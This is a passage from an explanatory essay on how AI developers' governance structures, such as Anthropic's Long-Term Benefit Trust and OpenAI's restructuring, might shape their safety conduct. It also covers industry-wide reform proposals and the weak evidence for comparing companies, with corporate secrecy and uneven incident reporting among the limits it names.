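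Even a structure that works may safeguard the conduct of only the company that adopts it. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take opportunities that guarded companies give up, and OpenAI did replace Anthropic at the Pentagon. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes changing the whole industry, either by converting the main AI companies into collectively owned nonprofits or by creating an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The nonprofits might struggle to raise enough money, since OpenAI started as a nonprofit and needed investors within four years. A publicly funded institution could avoid that problem, but governments would have to agree to pay for it and share control.

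Gadinis takes a middle position. He thinks Anthropic's structure can protect its promise but cannot fulfil it alone, because the company also has to find and report its own failures. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Even a fully independent trustee could miss a danger that nobody inside the company had noticed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises a related concern, that internal governance can become a formality.

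### Limits of the evidence

Three developers that differ in so many ways are too few to separate four explanations. Anthropic has founders who worry about AI's dangers, a trust, and customers who pay for reliability, so its caution fits three of the explanations equally well. Comparing OpenAI before and after October 2025 comes closest to an experiment, because state officials insisted on much of its new structure. But over the following year its models also became far more dangerous and its competitors became stronger, and either change could have affected its conduct.

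Founders also help to choose their companies' structures. People who fear powerful AI are more likely to set up something like the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the founders' beliefs could explain both the trust and Anthropic's caution. DeepMind is a partial check, because its founders also wanted independent oversight and Google refused. Google later took longer than Anthropic to disclose its break-ins, which is some evidence that structure matters even when founders have similar fears. But this is only one pair of companies, and DeepMind's founders no longer run the lab.

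The three cases aren't independent either. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Paul Christiano has served on oversight bodies at both. Google owns part of Anthropic, while Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) examines these circular financial ties. The developers also copy one another. According to Gadinis, two rivals adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first.

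Secrecy makes all of this harder. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's four appointees in April 2026 and Chris Liddell as a director elected by ordinary shareholders, but loops, writing in October, reverses the two. People who study Anthropic's charter closely can't agree on who elected a director, so they are unlikely to learn what the directors said about Mythos or the Pentagon. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that developers publish a map of their governance and a register of their decisions, which would give competitors little information about their models.

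Incident counts have a similar flaw, because they partly measure how hard each company looked and how much it published. A developer that searched fewer records than Anthropic did, or kept the results to itself, would appear to have safer models.
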